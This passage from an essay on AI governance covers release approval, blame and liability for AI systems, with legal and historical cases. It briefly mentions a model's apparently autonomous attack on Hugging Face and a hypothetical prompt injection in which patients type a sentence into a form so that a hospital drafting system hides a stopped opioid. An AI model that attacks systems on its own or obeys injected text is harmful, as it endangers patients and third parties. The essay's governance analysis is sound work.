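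OpenAI changed those rules. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality would be grounds for blocking a launch, based on testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. Testers' doubts now count for more, but the company still decides whether they are enough to block a launch.

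### Releases that may have bypassed the joint safety board

An approver can refuse only if the people who want to launch ask for approval. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint safety board to review major releases, but people have disputed whether releases in 2022 and 2023 went through it properly.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Former OpenAI employees said that the test included an early version of GPT-4 and broke OpenAI's internal safety procedures because the joint board had not approved the test. Microsoft first told The New York Times that the test had used no OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the company described the tests as small.

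The 2023 dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that Sam Altman had told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think the release needed the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer did not confirm this when Murati asked him. OpenAI's public position on the wider conflict rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023 had lost trust in him but had not acted out of concern about product safety. That finding is about the directors' motives, so it doesn't settle what Altman told Murati or whether the release needed a review.

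In both cases, the people who wanted to release a model could decide that no approval was necessary. A company can prevent this by letting the safety board decide which releases it reviews, and by setting up its software so that staff cannot give users access to a model until the board has recorded a decision.

### Effective challenge

In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the mathematical models that banks use, for example to estimate whether borrowers will repay. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, which means critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. These critics need incentives to find faults, which are stronger if they don't work for the team that built the model and their pay doesn't depend on its success. They also need the competence to understand the model and enough influence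 that people act on what they find.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge but describes it in terms of expertise, independence, and "organizational standing and influence". Independence is close to incentives but narrower, since a critic outside the development team can still own shares that will rise at launch. However, the guidance separately advises banks to watch for conflicts of interest.

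The new guidance is also weaker as a rule for AI. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because both are changing quickly. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unlawful or unsafe practices. Effective challenge is therefore a useful test to apply to AI developers, but no bank supervisor requires them to pass it.

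Applied to OpenAI's written rules, the three original tests give these results.

| Test | Safety Advisory Group, which cannot block | Chief executive, who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Mixed. Members are company leaders, and the leadership decides whether to renew their terms | Weak. The same person answers for safety, revenue and the launch date |
| Competence | Probably strong, since the group can ask for deeper tests | Depends on advisers, because a chief executive has little time for raw evidence |
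| Influence | Persuasion only, since OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations | Nearly complete, unless the Board steps in |

The advisory group and the chief executive have different weaknesses, so each could make up for the other's, but only if the chief executive can't easily ignore the group. If the Board received the group's objections and the chief executive's written answers before the launch, the group would have some influence without the power to block it.

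At Thiokol, Boisjoly had the competence and plainly wanted to find the fault, but he had no influence over the managers. Lund had the competence and a vote, but he stopped challenging the launch when Mason told him to change hats, which meant weighing the customer's wishes along with the evidence.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Critics also need to believe that they will keep their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the three had done.

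The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

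Both accounts could be partly right. A developer has good reason to protect information that could help attackers or competitors, and a researcher can break a real rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the policy allowed. Neither account describes a launch that the researchers had tried to block.

The firings' effect on dissent depends more on what the three's colleagues now believe than on who was right. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement. If five employees know about a fault and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 41 per cent. An approver would then see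 fewer objections and might conclude that the system had improved. OpenAI could limit the damage by telling staff exactly what they may share with outside evaluators and having someone independent of management review the dismissal of any safety researcher.

### Four ways to make refusal possible

An independent veto is the strongest remedy. The person who holds the veto should not depend on the launch for pay, promotion or future business, because that would put them in Thiokol's position. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, argues that deciding whether an AI system is safe requires independent oversight with enforceable authority. He considers the accord that technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 a good start, because it includes outside assessments and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. But the accord does not guarantee any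 public authority access to the systems or give one the power to penalise a company. Under such an arrangement, a company can still release a model that an assessor has reported to be dangerous.

Escalation to a board is easier to arrange, and it might have saved Challenger. Mulloy considered the dispute resolved at his own level, so he did not pass it up. A rule that left escalation to his judgement would therefore have failed. The rule would have to send every refusal to the final decision-maker, including those later withdrawn. The launch director would then have seen both of Thiokol's recommendations and could have asked what had changed between them. Escalation is less useful if the board is under the same commercial pressure as the executives.

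Protecting dissent can bring out objections that people would otherwise keep to themselves. In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies asked for such protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by members of its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The way an organisation asks for objections matters too. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, just after Thiokol's management had announced its decision, a manager asked everyone on the line whether they disagreed. Boisjoly said that nobody had polled him. Asking each engineer for a written yes or no before the managers spoke would have produced a different record.

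A company can also publish its refusals. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models show that launches can be stopped, but outsiders can't tell from either case whether an internal approver refused or a chief executive responded to public worry. Companies choose which refusals to announce, and a decision to hold back a model because it is too powerful can also serve as advertising. It would be more informative to publish how often safety advisers objected to a launch and how often the company went ahead anyway, after a delay if security requires it.

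### The case against a veto

A veto causes delay, and delay can do harm if the new system is safer or more useful than the old one. Altman has long argued that releasing AI to the public early is the best way to find and correct its flaws. The GPT-4o update gives this argument some support, because OpenAI noticed a fault that its tests had missed within three days of starting the release. But the users who found the fault had not agreed to be testers. OpenAI could also restore the old version, and early release is a much worse way to learn about faults that nobody can undo.

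Veto holders, like named approvers, have reason to refuse too often, and even good judges raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 per cent of updates are bad, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the bad ones and 30 per cent of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they will object to eight bad ones and 27 good ones. If every objection blocks a launch, the company holds up more than three good updates for each bad one it stops. The delays are worthwhile if the bad updates could help someone build a weapon, but much less clearly so if they make a chatbot annoying.

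Mulloy's complaint about new rules on the eve of a launch also has some merit. Someone with a veto who can invent a standard at the last minute is hard to plan around and hold to account. Setting the criteria early solves this. Thiokol's engineers had been trying since October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back. If they had succeeded, NASA might have had a temperature limit long before the countdown.

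The most serious objection is that a veto blurs responsibility. If a safety officer can stop a launch and doesn't, the chief executive can say the officer must have been satisfied, while the officer can say the chief executive made the decision. Something similar happened with Challenger, when Hardy relied on Thiokol's agreement and Lucas relied on Kilminster's signature. Boisjoly, who had fought harder than almost anyone to stop the launch, told the commission that managers have the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide.

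A temporary hold avoids much of this trouble. The safety officer could stop a launch for, say, two weeks by stating in writing which criterion the system fails. Only the board could lift the hold early, and the director who proposed doing so would have to sign a written statement of the reasons. The new bank guidance allows for cases where a bank sometimes needs a model before checks on it are finished. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. In urgent cases, an AI developer could likewise release a model to a few hundred vetted users during the hold, provided that it could still withdraw the model.

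## Who carries the blame and the legal liability

If a director lifts a safety officer's hold and the system then hurts someone, a good record will show who decided and why, but not who deserves the blame or who has to pay. Those last two questions can have different answers, because an executive can act badly without breaking a law, and a company can owe compensation even if nobody in it was at fault.

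### When nobody seems to be in control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause some harms for which nobody could be held responsible. His premise was that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. For ordinary products, this usually makes it clear who is responsible. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

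One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Some mistakes are also unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. He called such cases the responsibility gap, and he didn't expect society to close it by giving up the machines.

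The argument is weaker when applied to approvers. The weights of most AI products don't change between releases, so an approver can test the model that people will use, which the lift's manufacturer could not do. Matthias also dismissed statistics, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But an approver decides whether an error rate is acceptable. M. Hartley, the chief executive in the hospital example, accepted about 48 faulty letters a year and could have refused. Matthias allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, and approving a system despite a known limitation is a similar decision.

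A gap does remain for faults that no reasonable test would have found. There may be nobody to blame for these faults, but the law can still determine who pays. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but strict liability separates them by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every care. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt revised product liability rules that explicitly cover software. By 2023, Matthias was more concerned about power, telling The Irish Times that society could close the gap only by taking on the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

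### When the blame falls on the nearest person

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation instead.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and they estimated it from a tank that stayed full, so their estimate was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident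 primarily on human error.

Operators don't always get the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the accidents before they became widely known. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and the operator was visibly doing something at the time.

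An approver is usually far from the scene, which gives them some protection from blame. A signature removes part of that protection because reporters and lawyers can quickly find the name. A company that chooses somebody junior to sign can create, before anything has gone wrong, a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

### Three signatures on one form

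In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". One of them, the tracking condition, requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. For example, a program that drafts hospital letters should include an allergy because it matters to the patient's care. A program that includes allergies only when they appear at the top of the record may do well in tests and still fail this condition, because it would omit an allergy listed further down.

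The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect people. That person must also be able to see that others could rightly blame them for those effects. Responsibility often traces back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

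Suppose a junior pharmacist, the safety officer and the chief executive at another hospital all sign the same "approved by" line. The pharmacist has checked 100 test drafts. The safety officer has warned that nobody knows how often clinicians notice a missing allergy. The chief executive has set the launch date and controls the budget. The system then omits an allergy, and a patient is badly hurt.

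| Signer | Could decide | Knew or could find out | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior pharmacist | How carefully to check the 100 drafts | What was in those drafts | Careless or false test results |
| Safety officer | Whether to endorse the safety case, but not whether to launch | That the allergy check was unmeasured | Whether the warning was clear, and the decision to sign with it unresolved |
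| Chief executive | Whether to launch, wait, or pay for more tests | Everything in the file, and anything staff could find out | The launch and its conditions |

The chief executive can't escape blame by saying there was no time to read the file. Like the drunk driver, the executive caused the problem earlier, by setting a date that left no time. The safety officer would share responsibility for the launch if the rules gave the officer a veto. Even without a veto, the signature still matters, because by signing, the officer told everyone else that the warning no longer blocked the launch.

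The tracing condition is too weak for approval because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it, only one person has to understand the system. That person could be the pharmacist, who has no say over the launch. The hospital could then meet the condition even if the person with the power to refuse the launch did not understand the risk. For approval, that person has to understand it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

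On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat.

Vasquez had enough control to affect the outcome. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that she looked down for nearly a third of the trip and for five of the last six seconds or so. Her phone was streaming a video throughout. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

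The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and the distances support this. The car was travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, and was about 107 metres away when its sensors first detected her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered 30 metres. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in another 20.1² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, for a total of about 59 metres.

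But Vasquez had no control over how Uber had set up the car and the job:

- The software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, although the test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators routinely met people doing so.
- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, without fully replacing it.
- When the software detected an emergency that needed very hard braking, it waited one second in case the alarm was false. If a crash had by then become unavoidable, it did not brake hard to soften it.
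- In the autumn of 2017, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.
- The test division had no dedicated safety manager and seldom checked the videos of its drivers. It had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

The braking rule alone made a large difference. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 24 metres away. Braking at its normal limit could not have stopped the car in time, but by the same formula, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 20 mph instead of 39 mph.

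Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. In a letter, Polk (2019) said there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

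The NTSB, which does not decide legal fault, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and failing to deal with their loss of attention. The agency's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not make safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, 2019).

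Elish discussed the crash as a possible moral crumple zone while prosecutors were still considering charges. The description fits only partly, because Vasquez deserved some blame: she broke a rule meant for this situation, and paying attention would probably have helped. But people who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, and the investigators called her distraction a typical effect of this. A prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Uber had designed that job in a way that made failure likely, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

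Vasquez was an operator, and an operator's responsibility differs from an approver's. An operator has seconds to respond to the event in front of them, while an approver may have weeks and can insist on a second driver, working brakes or regular video checks, but cannot stop a particular crash. It makes sense to hold the operator responsible for what they did under the conditions they were given, and the approver for those conditions, including whether a person relied on to watch the road can realistically do so for hours.

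Uber told investigators that moving to one driver was an operational decision. If the company had recorded who approved it, prosecutors could have asked that person what they knew about the phone violations and why they thought one driver was enough. That person might have had a good answer, and the record would not have made Vasquez innocent, but it would have given prosecutors a reason to investigate people other than the driver.

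### What EU law attaches to approval

The EU's AI Act regulates approval most directly for high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control the ones it can't remove, and inform the system's users. It must then judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article sets no numerical limit and does not specify who in the company makes the judgement.

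Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it while it is in use can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Vasquez had training and could brake at any time, but she had little support against boredom. Neither article makes the overseer the approver, and having an overseer doesn't make the residual risk acceptable.

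The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to draw up a signed declaration of conformity before selling it, stating that the system meets the legal requirements. Under Annex V, the declaration must include the signer's name and job, the company they signed for, and a statement that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". Naming the signer therefore doesn't shift the company's responsibility onto them. In the terms used for the hospital, the declaration mainly attests to a fact, and the signer may not be the person who accepted the risk.

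None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. According to Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU laws regulate. The postponed provisions include Article 16, which contains the duty to draw up the declaration. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), therefore shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

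The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with weapons or loss of control, are acceptable. Developers choose the acceptable level themselves, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says they must define it in advance so that they can't adjust it just before a launch.

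The Code assigns responsibilities in much more detail than the Act. Executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks of their models. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, has to support and monitor that work without running the business that creates the risk. A committee of the board oversees the process, and somebody else assures the board that the process works. A company can allocate these duties differently, but the Code presumes that a company with this structure complies.

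Companies must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This addresses the problem of a safety officer who has the title but lacks the means to order another test. The developer must describe to the EU's AI Office how it decided to proceed and justify the risk, and it may redact only what national security law requires. But the provisions on accepting risk and allocating responsibility require no personal signature. The Code's "signatories" are companies, and fines under Article 101 of the Act also fall on the provider. The Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

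### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the law does not require a named executive to sign that decision. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to check their claims.

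The penalties in SB 53 also fall on the developer and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A large developer's average daily revenue is therefore more than the maximum fine for one violation.

New York and Illinois passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028, a first for a state law according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Auditors could tell a board whether the company followed its own approval process. Neither law appears to require an executive to sign off on a release personally, or to penalise an executive for approving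 one.

Ordinary law still applies to executives. A person who deceives investors can be charged with fraud, and an employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. Another California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This partly closes Matthias's responsibility gap in court, although the company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

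Courts may soon test whether a company is liable for what its model does autonomously. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports on a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that the attack broke California's computer crime law and that the model's autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Because the defendant is the company, the plaintiffs could win on every claim without the court establishing who inside OpenAI should have acted differently.

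### The White House commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made further promises at the White House in September 2026, in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They pledged to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power, and accept outside assessments. An independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the controls.

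The pledge is voluntary, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which often pursues companies for breaking public promises. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the pledge a start.

An executive breaks no law by ignoring the pledge, but the pledge could still have some effect. A board committee that receives regular reports will find it harder to claim later that it knew nothing, and a court might treat the companies' promises as evidence of what a careful developer does.

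### Executives who already sign at their own risk

Other industries have gone further. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they are responsible for the controls behind it. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million for doing so wilfully.

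Prosecutors have found it hard to prove what a chief executive knew. In the first big test, they accused Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, of directing an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

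Evidence on the effects of certification is mixed. Shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley passed, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors reacted much the same way whether or not executives certified on time. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' share prices rose when their executives certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to read, which may explain the difference. Both studies measured investors' reactions, so neither shows whether the executives took more care.

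Certification also suits accounts better than AI releases. Accounts mostly describe what has already happened, so an investigator can compare them with invoices and bank records. An approver of an AI system makes a judgement about the future, and harm alone does not prove that the judgement was dishonest or careless. The nearest equivalent would be for an executive to certify that the evidence given to the board is complete and that they have disclosed every serious objection, since an investigator could check both claims.

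Britain's Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms, relies less on proving what somebody knew. Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator must prove that failure, because the government dropped a plan to make managers prove they had acted properly.

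One case closely resembles the approval of an AI system. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. Many of its 5.2 million customers immediately had serious problems using their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly checked whether its supplier was ready to run the platform.

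Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances, much as an approver relies on a developer's test report. The regulator expected him to question those assurances, though not to test the platform himself. The bank was still held responsible and paid about 600 times as much in fines as he did.

Regulators have penalised few senior managers, considering how many the regime covers. In an early case in 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and he kept his job. A 2020 survey by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority found that about 95 per cent of firms thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to please their regulator, so the survey is better evidence that they broadly accept the regime than that it has made their decisions safer.

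### The case for making AI executives liable

Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that AI executives should face personal consequences too. He co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. He objects that AI leaders could make billions from decisions that endanger others while risking nothing themselves, and that companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. Executives can already be personally liable for misstating revenue to investors, but no comparable rule covers releasing a dangerous model.

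Tsetis would hold leaders liable if they release a system that they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He doesn't want to punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. From his own experience, he argues that leaders who face personal penalties look for dangers that are not on the checklist and make sure that bad news reaches them.

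American food and drug law holds executives to a strict standard. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had got into a warehouse where the company stored food. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem, but not that he intended any harm. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. Park was fined $250, but courts have since jailed executives under the same principle.

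The part of Tsetis's proposal about known serious risks would be the hardest to apply. Every frontier developer knows of serious risks when it releases a model, and several publish them, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. Taken literally, the proposal would make their chief executives liable for almost every major launch. A law would need to define which risks are unacceptable, but the EU Code leaves that to developers.

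Holding executives liable for the risks they knew about also gives them a reason not to find out. An executive who fears a lawsuit may decide not to order a test, or may ask staff to discuss bad results by phone. Scrushy's acquittal shows that an executive can succeed by claiming that subordinates hid the truth. The British approach deals with this better, because a manager who fails to ask an obvious question has not taken reasonable steps. Regulators would still have to decide which questions were obvious, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

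A company could also shift the risk to someone lower down. It might appoint a "model release officer" with an impressive title but no power to delay a launch, and that person would take the blame as a moral crumple zone. Britain reduces this danger by requiring regulators to approve the appointment and firms to map out who is responsible for what. Even so, the people best able to do the job may refuse it if they could lose their savings over a fault they had no budget to fix.

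The threat of losing money may change an executive's behaviour less than Tsetis hopes. Insurance or the employer often covers legal costs and some damages. In the earlier share example, the executive stood to gain $500,000 from a launch, about six times what Abarca paid. Taking back bonuses or banning someone from senior jobs might matter more. A prison sentence certainly would, but prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, often after an attacker had misused the model in a way that nobody at the company intended.

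Some people fear that personal liability would stifle innovation. Tsetis, who founded a supplement company, replies that it helped him win customers' trust and build a successful business, but his is only one founder's experience. His industry also can't be used as evidence that personal liability can replace outside review, because companies in the United States can sell supplements without first proving to the government that the products are safe. Named approvers already have reasons to refuse too often, and the threat of prison would give them another.

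The case for holding people liable is much stronger when they hide evidence or ignore warnings than when they approve a system that later causes harm. Investigators can check emails, budgets and the approval file without deciding how much risk society should tolerate. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised cybersecurity concerns months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. If the report is right, liability under a law limited to concealment and ignored warnings would depend on who received the warnings and what they did next. An executive who disclosed the same warnings, responded to them and turned out to be wrong would face much less legal risk.

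### Matching the blame to the power to decide

The examples suggest that when several people sign, each person's responsibility should depend on what they had the authority to stop, what they knew or should have asked, and what staff, time and money they had to act on it. Someone who had all of these should answer for the decision. The junior pharmacist had some of the information but almost no authority or resources, so should answer only for the test results. A chief executive can always ask for more information and usually controls the money, so has the weakest excuse.

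If a company wants a safety officer to be answerable for a launch, it has to give the officer the power to delay it and a budget for tests before the launch. If it won't, the sign-off form should record that the officer advised and somebody else decided. Investigators should look at how the company actually made decisions, since it can write "full authority" into a job description and still overrule the officer every time.

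A signature should not reduce the company's own liability. The company chose the signer, set the deadline, kept most of the profit and has far more money to compensate the victims. If a signature could remove that liability, the company would save money by finding the cheapest person willing to sign. A fine for the approver should therefore come on top of whatever the company owes, as it did at TSB. The company should also have to pay when every signer took reasonable care but the product was still defective.

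## When the system changes after approval

An approver can fairly answer only for the system they approved, and few systems stay the same for long. An approval can therefore remain valid on paper after the reasons for it no longer hold. In the hospital example, M. Hartley's authorisation of DraftNote 4.1 runs until January 2028. Any of these hypothetical changes could happen before then.

| What changes | At the hospital | Do the original reasons survive? |
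|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier replaces version 4.1 with version 4.2 | No. The six omissions in 1,000 drafts came from version 4.1 |
| Tools or data | The trust connects the system to family doctors' prescribing records | No. The system may now list medicines the patient has stopped taking, a fault nobody tested for |
| The users | Temporary doctors start checking drafts at night | Perhaps. The trust measured the 80 per cent catch rate with permanent staff and has to measure it again |
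| What attackers know | Patients learn that a sentence typed into the online admission form makes the system hide the fact that the hospital stopped an opioid | No. The test drafts contained no deliberate tampering, so nobody accepted this risk |
| A safeguard | A redesigned screen hides the allergy list behind a tab | No. Hartley answered J. Moran's objection by saying the list would appear beside every draft |

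Anyone who compared the approval record with the system in use on the wards could catch three of the five changes. The new model and the new data link don't match the recorded configuration, and hiding the allergy list breaks one of the record's conditions. They would miss the temporary doctors and the tampering patients, because every entry in the record would still be accurate.

Many changes don't matter, such as a corrected spelling on a button. To identify the ones that do, the trust can reread Hartley's stated reasons and check whether each is still true.

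### An approval that runs out

A time-limited approval has five parts: the exact version and configuration it covers, an expiry date, measurable triggers for an earlier review, a person who watches for them, and someone with authority to suspend use.

Software can enforce the first part. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, built an AI agent that writes database queries, which a person must approve before they run on real data. The program ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact action, so if the agent changes the query or its date range, it needs a new approval. In ten planned fault tests, the agent had no unapproved outside effects.

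That design controls single actions, but a hospital could similarly fingerprint the model, its instructions and its settings, and block any combination that Hartley had not approved. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the hospital also needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes. Fingerprinting will not detect staffing changes, such as new night staff.

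When an approval has an expiry date, the system stops if everyone is too busy to renew the approval, rather than running until somebody objects. The expiry date also forces people to look for slow changes that no trigger measures.

Hartley's record has a date and a trigger, but it makes "pharmacists" in general responsible for monitoring and gives nobody the power to suspend the system. The trust could name Moran as the monitor, with a deputy for holidays, and let either of them switch off the system for 72 hours without Hartley's agreement. Suspending can reasonably require less authority than approving, because the trust can quickly reverse a mistaken suspension. Only Hartley should be able to extend the approval or restart the system early. Clinicians also need to stay practised at writing the letters themselves, or the trust will find it very hard to switch the system off.

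### Who decides that a change matters

US federal policy used to require agencies to reauthorise their computer systems at least every three years. If a harmful change happens at a random point in a three-year cycle, the next review is 18 months away on average. The government dropped the fixed interval in 2016 and encouraged agencies to adopt what NIST calls ongoing authorisation. The Defense Department has a similar scheme called continuous authorisation to operate.

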